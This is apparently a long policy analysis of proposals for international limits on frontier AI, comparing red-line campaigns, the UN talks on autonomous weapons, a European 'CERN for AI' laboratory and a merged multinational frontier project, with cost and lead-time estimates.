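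The Barbados summit sought common principles that states could adapt to their own systems, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. It did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. One reason uniform rules would be hard to carry out, a UN envoy said, is that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six.

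Two speakers at the summit proposed ways to give voluntary promises some force without waiting for a treaty. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers of AI services to have the power to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, which he said 18 heads of state and government had signed by then, before they could enter a market. A country can set such conditions through its own laws and contracts, which is quicker than negotiating a treaty. But the conditions apply only to companies that want to sell there, and a company could still train a dangerous system elsewhere. A country with a small market also has little bargaining power unless countries with larger markets join it.

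### A limit proposed by OpenAI

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

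The proposal includes a way of measuring progress, which most red lines lack. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For each piece of a text, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the piece that follows. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would score 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

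Perplexity is attractive because two inspectors with the same model and the same text should get the same score, but it measures danger only indirectly. Two models with equal scores may differ greatly in what they can do once their developers have trained them to use tools or work on long tasks. If developers divide text into pieces differently, their scores also can't be compared without an adjustment. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that, so someone would have to find out at which score monitoring starts to fail.

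The post also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is an invitation to other companies from the leaders of OpenAI, which says that pausing training in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals accepted the same restraint, so it has a reason to want a binding rule. Governments could use this support, but they would still have to supply what the post leaves out.

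Governments' next target dates are in late 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. He told a parliamentary committee that he was drawing a "line in the sand" and that humans must remain in control. A red line could serve that aim, but negotiators would still have to define it.

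### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for much longer. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to declare national moratoria on such weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. Diplomats took up the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and campaigners want to add one on autonomous weapons.

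The content of such a protocol is now fairly clear. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the others. Before the latest conference, a group of government experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

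Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's members start negotiating rules. Campaigners wanted them to set a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, the same deadline the Global Call later chose for AI red lines.

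The UN talks on killer robots in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as reported in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Over the next two years, experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding agreement was still open. The Red Cross considered it a missed opportunity.

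Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts' earlier mandate didn't include preparing an instrument for adoption on this timetable. But the two-year extension didn't settle any of the questions that determine whether a rule is binding. If everything goes to plan, states will have a text 15 years after Heyns's report and may then decide that it is only advisory.

### How one state can block

The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus in Geneva, so any one of them can block a proposal. Supporters of a binding rule therefore gain little from having a large majority there. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A few opponents couldn't stop that resolution because the committee decides by vote.

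The consensus rule also affects proposals that nobody formally vetoes, because diplomats who know that a powerful state will object can weaken a text until that state no longer objects. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language in this way, and advocacy groups blamed Russia most. CNA attributes the softer result to opposition from large arms producers. Human Rights Watch had complained before the conference that some states were "weaponizing" the rule.

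The Global Call's website describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and presents this as a reason for optimism because even rivals want to avoid a disaster. In Geneva, states could agree only on two more years of work. States may agree that an outcome would be terrible and still disagree about whether a particular weapon makes it more likely, or whether they can safely give up the weapon while an opponent might keep it.

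Supporters of limits can avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. The Global Call cites the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which a coalition of smaller powers and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. But states outside such a treaty remain free to build and use the weapons. This would be an especially serious problem for frontier AI, since a few companies in the US and China do most of the leading work.

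### How far weapons differ from frontier AI

A rule on autonomous weapons restricts one use of technology, and some of the weapons don't involve AI at all. Most frontier models are general-purpose systems that the same company may sell to hospitals, banks and armies. Limits on their development would affect far more people than a weapons protocol, and governments might be even more reluctant to accept them. Existing law also differs. International humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use, but no comparably settled international law specifies when a company must stop training a model.

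Other differences make frontier AI look easier to limit than autonomous weapons. Governments at the weapons talks are negotiating over arms they want for themselves, whereas limits on frontier AI would mainly restrict private companies. Some of these companies are asking for common rules, which arms-producing states have not done in Geneva. A large training run might also be easier for inspectors to detect than autonomy in a weapon, because it needs so many chips. After an attack, public evidence often doesn't establish how much a human was involved.

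The separation isn't complete. Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, and frontier development is largely concentrated in the same way. According to the Global Call's website, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop two limits from its $200 million contract with the US Department of War, one on domestic mass surveillance and the other on fully autonomous weapons. If governments see frontier AI chiefly as a source of military power, they will probably negotiate any treaty on it as they have in the weapons talks.

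The weapons case therefore shows how international procedure and military rivalry can obstruct an agreement, and it is a strong reason not to expect consensus among all the major powers within months. It is a poor guide to some other AI rules, such as those a parliament can impose on companies under its own laws.

### Speed, and who got the blame

Governments moved fastest on agreements that required them to give up the least. Macron's count of 18 leaders came two weeks after six countries had signed the Paris Call, a much faster pace than that of any arms treaty. King Charles and several AI companies took about three months, from a first meeting in September to a reception on 4 December, to produce ten principles on keeping AI under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped organise the discussions, said the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej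 Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Neither the Paris Call nor Guterres's framework has a date yet for turning promises into duties, so Segerie could not defend them well by replying that the Montreal Protocol also started small. Binding international limits on frontier AI are still a goal for late 2027 at the earliest, and the nearer-term opportunities are in national law and conditions for market access.

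None of the officials and campaigners quoted by CNA, A News or Human Rights Watch blames a joint project for the delay over autonomous weapons. Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute has itself proposed a joint training facility, criticised states for treating more talk as enough. In Barbados, Guterres complained of fragmented protections and governments that were "playing catch-up".

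The lack of complaints isn't conclusive, because people may not notice, or admit, that another initiative has taken up their time. The Barbados summit offers a small sign of how attention could shift. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's formal call to action on AI safety urged governments and investors to spend more on AI capacity in poorer countries. Shared resources like these are usually easier to agree on than prohibitions. But the same summit produced the appeal for a risk framework, and poorer countries may take more interest in common rules if they can test and use the technology themselves.

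The weapons talks are better evidence, because no joint laboratory competed with them. Experts had worked on the issue for years and, by the end, a large majority of states favoured negotiations, but states still failed to agree on a binding rule. Cancelling every plan for a CERN for AI would leave the same obstacles for frontier AI, starting with powerful states that don't want others to restrict them.

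## A European or middle-power laboratory

Segerie expects governments to build a catch-up laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations has produced the most detailed design for one, making the case in 2024 and publishing an institutional blueprint in early 2025. EU officials have since adopted the name "CERN for AI", but they have mostly funded computing capacity and have not founded the laboratory.

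### What the blueprint proposes

The laboratory's proposed mission is to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up useful applications. The 2024 report advises the EU not to try to beat American companies at their own methods, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of confidential know-how. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems that can be mathematically proven to stay within set bounds. Most of these approaches could fail, and the Centre for Future Generations thinks it would be enough if about one in ten succeeded.

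At least a quarter of staff spending and computing power would go to foundational research. The rest could go to training large models, building applications and designing hardware. One of the hardware ideas is a tamper-resistant chip feature that would directly help with red lines by helping inspectors verify how the owner is using the chip.

A Member Representative Board of national political representatives would set strategy and have ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still serves the mission and the other on training and releasing larger models. The laboratory's leaders would run daily operations, and companies would only advise.

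The laboratory would also set capability thresholds for itself. It would publish its early models openly, then license more dangerous ones to vetted firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could only send them queries. These rules resemble red lines, but they would apply only to the laboratory.

The plan calls for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips, at one to five sites, with a central hub for staff. The Centre wants few sites because the chips must constantly exchange data during training, and distance slows this down. At about €65,000 each, the units alone would cost €13 billion. Networking and buildings bring the initial investment to about €24.5 billion. A staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 a year, adds €4.5 billion over three years. With energy and other running costs, the total comes to €31.5 billion.

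The blueprint rejects CERN's legal form because governments usually need years to set up a treaty organisation. It recommends an EU Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership, and notes that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, began operating ten months after it was proposed. But recruiting staff would be harder than setting up the legal body. The blueprint cites EU auditors who found that EuroHPC had struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff. The laboratory would need more than 80 times as many, and would compete with companies that offer leading researchers millions of dollars in shares.

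### What the Commission has funded instead

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The EU also announced InvestAI, a €200 billion programme, at the summit. *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario by AI researchers, policy analysts and investors, describes most of that sum as repackaged money and hoped-for private investment.

The Commission's main projects are computing centres. The EU has 19 AI factories, which give researchers and startups access to supercomputers. It caps investment in each factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 GB200s, or one-fortieth of what the Centre wants for its laboratory. The planned gigafactories would be much larger. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expected five of them to provide more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. In late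 November 2026, von der Leyen still described the gigafactories as planned, although their number had risen to seven, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

If the EU finishes five gigafactories of that size, together they will hold more than the 400,000 chips the Centre's laboratory would have. Europe would then have roughly the hardware for a CERN for AI, but still no single organisation with its own researchers and a common programme for using it.

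Other schemes spread money and access even more widely. Nineteen member states, coordinated by Germany, have designed a joint AI project under the EU's state-aid rules, and 11 of them will subsidise the participants directly, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. RAISE, the Commission's programme for AI in science, now collects pledges of models, computing time and training from companies and foundations. CERN itself will work with Mistral on a large physics model as part of RAISE, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Segerie also counts the Commission's Frontier AI Initiative as a sign of political momentum.

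Hoos and Irgens say that none of this is a CERN for AI. They are the chair and deputy chair of the board of CAIRNE, the network of European AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE. They object in particular to the Commission comparing both the gigafactories and a bundle of research grants to CERN. CAIRNE lists six features that it thinks made CERN successful, and the Centre's design has only some of them.

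| CAIRNE's account of CERN | The Centre's laboratory |
|---|---|
| A treaty between governments | An EU Joint Undertaking |
| Public money only, and independence from industry | Companies could contribute money but would only advise |
| One scientific and one political delegate per country | Political delegates, with expert boards to advise them |
| Stable funding over decades | Three years at first, with a call for longer commitments |
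| Physical concentration | One staff hub and up to five computing sites |
| Visiting researchers who take their knowledge home | Similar, through programmes with partner institutions |

The most important difference for safety is the funding. A laboratory that needs money from AI companies may find it harder to publish results that embarrass them, even if the companies have no vote. The lack of a treaty matters less at first, but it would let governments stop paying more easily after a few years.

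Europe's worry about its own decline does fit the comparison with CERN quite well. Hoos and Irgens recall that CERN's founders wanted to stop scientists from leaving for the United States. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, describes Louis de Broglie, the physicist who officially proposed the laboratory in 1949, as concerned with decline.

By the end of November 2026 the Commission was emphasising the use of AI more than building the most capable models. Von der Leyen conceded that Europe "may be behind" in frontier models and needed to speed up, but mostly talked about getting AI into hospitals, factories and farms. Her envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented ten initiatives, one of which would raise Europe's share of global computing capacity to 15 per cent. He gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews'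 *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The initiatives the Commission has highlighted don't include a central laboratory. The Commission will review progress in March 2027, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*.

### The price of catching up

Spread over three years, the Centre's budget comes to €10.5 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At one dollar to the euro, the Centre's annual budget would be about 1.4 per cent of that total, and the average company among the four would invest about 17 times as much as the Centre.

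This comparison makes the laboratory look weaker than it would be, because the four companies also build data centres to serve their users and rent out computing power. If only a tenth of their investment went into developing new models, each would spend about $18 billion a year on it, and the laboratory would have more than half that amount. The real share could be well above or below a tenth. The laboratory would also buy most of its equipment at the start, when it would matter most.

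Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of staying at the frontier more directly. They project that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and that the most expensive single training run will rise from about $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion. On these figures, the laboratory's initial €24.5 billion would buy a leading cluster even in 2028. But they warn that their method is unreliable, and they cite much higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive that a training run will cost $5–10 billion by 2026. A developer also has to pay for the many experiments and failed attempts needed to produce one good model.

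The laboratory might therefore afford one competitive model but would struggle to keep up afterwards. AI chips last about four years, and in these projections the price of a leading cluster nearly doubles every year, so governments would soon have to find another large sum.

They have also missed the Centre's target date, since it sized the laboratory to be competitive by 2026. Reddel and Pataki, two of its staff, warned in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up would cost more the longer the EU waited. Governments that started now would need a larger budget to reach the same position relative to the companies.

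### Would it stay two or three generations behind?

In *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, Segerie estimates a lag of two or three generations, which is hard to test because a generation has no fixed length. If each generation lasts a year, the predicted lag is two or three years, but if companies release a new one every few months, it could be under a year.

Mistral's record partly supports him. In 2024 its best model ranked eleventh on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard on which users rate models' answers, and no other European model ranked higher. But a rank can't be converted into months behind the frontier, and Mistral is a private company that never had anything like €30 billion of public money. Abecassis and colleagues view Mistral more favorably, grouping it with the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a company that came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

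Open-weight models point to a lag well short of two years. Their developers, who publish the trained model for anyone to download, usually have far less money than the leading US companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the models' lag at about four months. Abecassis and colleagues give three months for certain capabilities, but more than six months where they compare national strategies.

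They probably overstate how well a new laboratory would do, however. The best open-weight developers already have experienced teams, while a public laboratory would first have to recruit one. Comparisons of released models also miss the systems that companies keep private. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from public release in 2026, for example, so the most advanced systems were ahead of what outsiders could download or buy.

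A laboratory with the full budget and an experienced staff could plausibly end up less than a year behind the companies. Segerie's estimate looks more realistic for a laboratory that governments underfund or spread over too many countries. Given how the EU has spent its money so far, there is a serious risk of that happening.

### A partnership of middle powers

In a blueprint published in Oxford in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues propose a wider partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and computing power but are too small to reach the frontier alone. By their count, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They argue that countries without their own frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could restrict access, or use less AI and fall behind.

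Members would pool computing power, data and researchers. The blueprint presents the prospects for recruiting researchers as good because 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. That number includes anyone born elsewhere who has since moved to an American company. The partnership might invite these people, but the number doesn't show how many would join.

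The partnership would have a few core facilities, too few for every member to host one, and would link other data centres across borders. The Centre for Future Generations thinks a widely spread training run would be far too inefficient, but Abecassis and colleagues describe the advantage of concentration as marginal. The disagreement matters politically because each government will want a site on its own territory. If the Centre is right, most members would have to pay for machines in another country.

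The blueprint also claims that members would gain influence in international negotiations even if they didn't lead the field. A country that can fall back on its own model has less to fear from an American threat to cut off access, so it can hold out for better terms. Members could also offer to limit their own development in return for limits elsewhere. But a government with no frontier programme gives up almost nothing by agreeing to such a limit, so its offer puts little pressure on Washington or Beijing.

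The partnership would still need American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges. The US could refuse to sell them if the partnership became a nuisance. The blueprint also says that only models close to the frontier would reduce members' dependence, so a laboratory far behind the frontier would bring them little extra influence.

More influence would not necessarily lead to red lines either. Members would have spent billions on a frontier programme and would expect economic and military benefits from it. In the talks on autonomous weapons, governments that wanted the weapons resisted a binding rule, and members of the partnership could come to resist a limit on frontier AI for the same reason. The partnership would help most if its founding agreement committed members to seek limits before they had a successful model to protect.

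### Leverage without a laboratory

*Europe 2031*, published in June 2026, is an 18,000-word story about a continent that makes the wrong choices. Two of its co-authors, Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, also wrote the Centre's reports on a CERN for AI. Juijn said the aim was to "wake up the European continent", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

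In the story, Germany and France propose in 2027 that critical public services use only European AI. A powerful open model then sets off a wave of ransomware attacks. The organisations that have already switched to European systems suffer most because their defences are well behind the frontier. In 2028 the US forces the Netherlands to restrict exports by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers depend on, and gives the Dutch nothing in return. A year later the US rations access to its best models and gives most of Europe a lower priority. By 2031 it is trying to take control of ASML itself.

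The story's lesson is that Europe should try to become indispensable to other countries, because it cannot become self-sufficient. The accompanying recommendations call for huge investments in computing, in partnership with American companies, and for a small coalition of European and other middle powers. Its members could use their positions in the chip supply chain to demand access to frontier models or safer ones. The coalition might also mediate between the US and China. According to the recommendations, Europe is no longer likely to compete meaningfully in large language models, which is a big change of position for Juijn and Petropoulos.

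Segerie cites *Europe 2031* to support his argument, and the story does make a good case against settling for a weak European model. But it is fiction, and it explicitly states that it is not a prediction. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike objects that the story buries most of its assumptions and ignores the danger of committing to a scenario that turns out to be wrong. The remedy is also doubtful, because a data centre in the Netherlands that runs American models on American chips might leave Europe almost as dependent as before.

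The scenario and the Oxford blueprint agree on a coalition of middle powers but disagree on whether it needs its own frontier model. For a campaign on red lines, the advantage of the scenario's version is that the coalition could start bargaining now, using the chip supply chain it already has. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* similarly recommends that the EU map its semiconductor dependencies and invest in strengthening its leverage. But neither text makes red lines the main demand, and a government could easily use all its leverage to get access.

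### Has Europe traded limits for capacity?

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 and has kept funding computing capacity, so it has managed to regulate AI and build infrastructure at the same time. On 16 September 2026, von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She told EU lawmakers that she would invite the leading companies to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Segerie's remark that von der Leyen hadn't spoken about AI risks in a long time is therefore out of date. Supporting a voluntary slowdown creates no legal duty, but her interest in gigafactories evidently didn't stop her from raising AI risks.

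The EU's July 2026 agreement to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, which apply to AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, is a more plausible example of diversion. Concern about competitiveness probably contributed, since the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. But the Commission also argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and it is unclear which reason mattered more.

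Snabe's later plan shows that the Commission's advisers still see lighter rules and more investment as parts of one policy. It lists simpler regulation and targeted financing among four conditions for success, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026).

Nothing suggests that the proposal for a laboratory contributed to the delay. The Centre's blueprint would have the laboratory adopt the kind of safety framework that the AI Act's code of practice prescribes, and *Europe 2031* strongly supports that code. Officials who wanted to reduce companies' paperwork did not need a laboratory to justify doing so. The postponed duties also have little to do with losing control of frontier models, which the Act covers in separate rules.

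The author list of the Oxford blueprint is more direct evidence that the two causes share people. Its lead drafter, Charles Martinet, listed CeSIA as one of his two affiliations. Another co-author came from The Future Society, which helped launch the Global Call. Segerie is also a co-author, and the blueprint appeared two months after he launched the campaign for red lines. The blueprint argues that a partnership could feasibly produce frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with his later memo. He may have changed his mind, or accepted wording he wouldn't have chosen himself in a document with 29 authors.

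Some people who could campaign for red lines have therefore spent time on a joint project, so the two groups are less separate than Segerie suggests. The time spent seems small, since five people wrote the Centre's blueprint in five months, which is at most about two person-years of work. Segerie's estimates imply that about 100 people do advocacy in AI safety governance, so even if these five would otherwise have joined them, the loss would be around 2 per cent of a year's advocacy.

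His worry about politicians is harder to check because no European leader yet has a laboratory to cite as proof of acting on AI. Leaders could also cite the gigafactories, which would go ahead even if everyone stopped promoting a CERN for AI.

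## One merged project for frontier AI

Even Segerie thinks a merged frontier project, unlike a European laboratory, would do a lot for safety if it came with a pause. Brundage published the main plan for a merger around the end of 2024. He wants companies and countries to pool their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, that would gradually become the world's leading developer. Most smaller and slower AI projects could continue outside it.

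### Four steps, with security first

The coalition would start small, and its first job would be to make AI hard to steal. Brundage says today's data centres are either large or secure, but not both. Some chips already have a protected area that is harder to steal from, but a full-sized model doesn't fit in it. Demand for chips is so high that no single company can press chipmakers such as Nvidia for something better, so governments would probably have to. Members would also develop location trackers and tamper-proof identity numbers for chips. They would then build large, secure data centres, perhaps sharing the power supply and guards while each company kept its own machines. An agency such as the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, might regularly test their security by trying to break in.

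In the second step, members would work on safety together. Companies would red-team one another's models, attacking them to find flaws, and use AI systems as safety researchers under human supervision. Outside scientists could study how the most capable models work without anyone having to publish them. Members would also combine their separate safety policies into one plan and ask experts, governments and the public how much risk to accept. Brundage's example is whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next tier of capability.

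Only then would members pool computing power, engineers and secret training methods to build more capable AI. They would focus on one or a few systems and test them each time computing power or capability rose by a set amount. Brundage expects progress to speed up at this point and calls this step the most dangerous of the four if members take it carelessly.

In the last step, the project would distribute the benefits. It could use its best system to work on problems in medicine or energy, offer remote access to that system, and place weaker versions in secure data centres around the world. It might also publish some weaker models. The steps would overlap in practice, and members could sell useful by-products early on, which would help keep them interested.

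Brundage's shorthand for all this is "The 5-4-5 Plan". Each number is the top of a scale:

- **Level 5 security** protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The scale comes from RAND, a US research institute. Brundage's test is that nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.
- **Level 4 safety** corresponds to the aims of the second step. Members would understand when a system stays reliable and aligned with human values, and would have agreed on milestones and risk thresholds for keeping it that way.
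- **Level 5 capability** means AI that can outperform any human organisation on any well-specified task that people do on computers.

The order of the steps matters more than the numbers. If members pooled their capabilities first, somebody would probably steal the result, and the members would not yet have agreed on when to stop.

### Why merge at all?

Brundage's moral argument is that superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so everyone deserves a share of the benefits and the developers should answer to all of humanity. One of his two practical reasons is that the people who know how to make AI safe and secure are scattered across companies. The best safety researcher helps only one company, which may not have the most capable model. In a merged project, that person would work on the system that matters most.

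This is a good argument for sharing expertise, but companies can share some of it without merging. In September 2026 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A merger would still make better use of the experts, because a company has good reason to hide its training methods from a competitor's testers, and that reason would mostly disappear if the two companies' staff worked for the same project.

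The other practical reason for a merged project is that, if it were far ahead of everyone else, it could take the time to deal with a safety problem. Several companies now have models of similar capability, so any of them that stops to do this may fall behind.

### How long a lead would last

How long the project could stop depends on its lead. If the best outsider would need L months to reach the project's present capability, the project can halt completely for L months before the outsider catches up. If it instead continues at a fraction s of the outsider's speed, the lead lasts L ÷ (1 − s) months, so working at half the outsider's speed doubles the time.

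Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months. This suggests that if every leading American company joined and the best outsider were an open-weight developer, the project could stop for roughly four months, or work at half speed for eight, before the outsider caught up. Unreleased models and pooled computing power might make the lead longer. But if one leading company stayed out, the project would start with almost no lead.

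Limits on outsiders would let the project stop for much longer. If a treaty held them to half their present speed, the project could stop for eight months instead of four. If the treaty stopped them altogether, there would be no deadline. The merger's main safety benefit therefore requires either a very large lead or restrictions on everyone outside, which some treaty packages, such as Belfield's, would include. Brundage accepts that outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down, and says that his plan is not enough on its own.

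The order of his steps also creates a problem. Members would gain most of their lead in the third step, when they pool their computing power and secrets. But they are supposed to settle the safety plan in the second, while his plan still lets companies advance their own models. The extra time from the lead would therefore come after much of the work that needs it. Members could solve this by agreeing to slow down together during the second step, but then a limit would have to come before the merger.

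A lead also does little against dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability. An outsider whose model can help design a new biological weapon is dangerous even if it is far behind the project. Brundage can't rule this problem out. He suggests that the project could use its own AI to strengthen society's defences, and that physical protection against disease would also help.

### Rogue projects

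Some outsiders might try to compete at the frontier anyway. There may be no international law against this at first. Brundage expects members to watch such "rogue" projects through surveillance and espionage, as governments already watch foreign AI programmes. The project's own AI could help by looking for suspicious chip sales or for scientists who have stopped publishing.

Brundage also hopes to make outsiders less efficient. The project would absorb useful ideas from around the world but let few of its own leak out. It might divide its training secrets among teams so that no single defector could take them all. But scientists who know only part of a system are worse at finding its faults, and dividing the secrets would undo some of the pooling that justified the merger. Brundage worries that this secrecy might also make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. If so, he would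 rely on the project having more computing power than anyone else.

That might work for a while, since America has a large share of the world's AI computing capacity. But Brundage expects China to become more competitive within several years as it builds its own chip industry, so an advantage in chips is a poor substitute for an agreement that includes China.

### Why would companies and countries join?

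Brundage concedes that a CERN for AI has a low "policy readiness level", by which he means that nobody has worked out a plan detailed enough to show how it could work, and in particular why companies and governments would want to take part.

He suggests that countries might join to get access to advanced AI, to influence how the project uses it, or to please an ally. They might also expect a rival's military AI to become less threatening as the project's share of the world's AI capability grew. Companies could gain prestige and government contracts, and might see joining as a way to avoid harsh regulation or nationalisation.

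The fear of government intervention has become more concrete since he wrote. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. This encouraged the companies to cooperate, but on a standards body, which would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up their own models. Companies that want protection from sudden government orders will prefer the arrangement that provides it and requires the least of them.

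Brundage proposes starting the project by having members take turns raising their contributions. Company A might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, company B would match it, and A would then go to 3 per cent. They could also sign an assurance contract, which would take effect only once enough of them had signed. He thinks this way nobody would ever have to take a major risk at any one moment. This seems right for the early steps, since two companies could share research on secure data centres and lose very little. The last rounds look much riskier, because a company that has handed over most of its computing power can no longer compete if the others pull out.

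Companies also have more to lose now than when Brundage wrote the plan. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Investors who bought at that price presumably expect the company to keep selling its own frontier models. They would want to know what they would get in exchange if the company joined the project, but Brundage leaves open which technology the project would give away and which its members could sell.

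Competition law is another obstacle. Brundage suspects that governments would have to grant special permission for at least parts of the plan. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver just to let companies coordinate on safety standards. US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought such exemptions, according to Fladgate. He worried that the companies already at the frontier would entrench their position. A full merger would raise that concern most strongly, although a government that wanted one could change the law.

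The plan may also take too long. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as the summer of 2027. Members could hardly design new chips and build secure data centres by then. Brundage says governments and companies should still do the security work urgently, even if they never merge anything.

### Power, theft and a shared mistake

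A single project could give whoever controlled it more power than any AI company has today. Brundage agrees that a badly designed one could make the concentration of power much worse. He proposes centralising the machines while sharing decisions among many parties. Governments and the public would help set rules for the AI's behaviour. The biggest decisions would need approval from many parties, much as US states must ratify a change to the constitution. Some decisions might go to people chosen by lot, partly so that a country with a secret project couldn't vote to slow the others down while it caught up.

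He points out that CERN already combines central machines with shared control. But nobody can use a particle accelerator to overpower the other members. A government that hosted the AI project's main data centres could seize them, and voting rules alone wouldn't stop it. Splitting the machines among several countries would reduce this danger but give the project more sites to guard.

Theft is a related worry, because one break-in could expose the work of every leading company. But a thief today can choose the least protected of several companies with similar models. Merging would leave fewer places to attack and make each a more valuable target. This would probably be an improvement if the project met Brundage's standard of security first, but members that merged before then could easily end up worse off.

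Competition also has a safety benefit that a merger might lose. When companies train models in different ways, researchers can compare them, and a mistake in one design needn't affect the others. If the whole world used one design, a hidden flaw could be in every copy, with no rival model to reveal it. Brundage comes closest to answering this when he proposes red teaming among the companies, access for outside scientists, and allowing a small number of systems instead of just one. These measures would help, but people who have worked on the same system for years may come to share the same blind spots. The project could keep separate teams with different methods and reward them for finding each other's mistakes, though this would duplicate some work.

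Brundage also admits that the project could turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He wants its founders to discuss in advance how they would wind it down if it failed.

### The United States and China

Brundage would like the US to lead from the beginning. Its closest intelligence allies would join early, along with countries vital to the chip industry, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks members can't put off the question of China for long. He sees a serious possibility that the US and China would both take part if members did the security work openly, because most of the project needn't be secret and both countries want to avoid a catastrophe.

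A merger would require more trust between the United States and China than a treaty on limits would. Under a treaty, each country could keep its own laboratories and check what the other was doing, while in a merged project each would be helping to build a system that the other might seize or misuse. The proposed starting coalition could make that trust harder to build, since the Chinese government might see it as an American alliance trying to get ahead.

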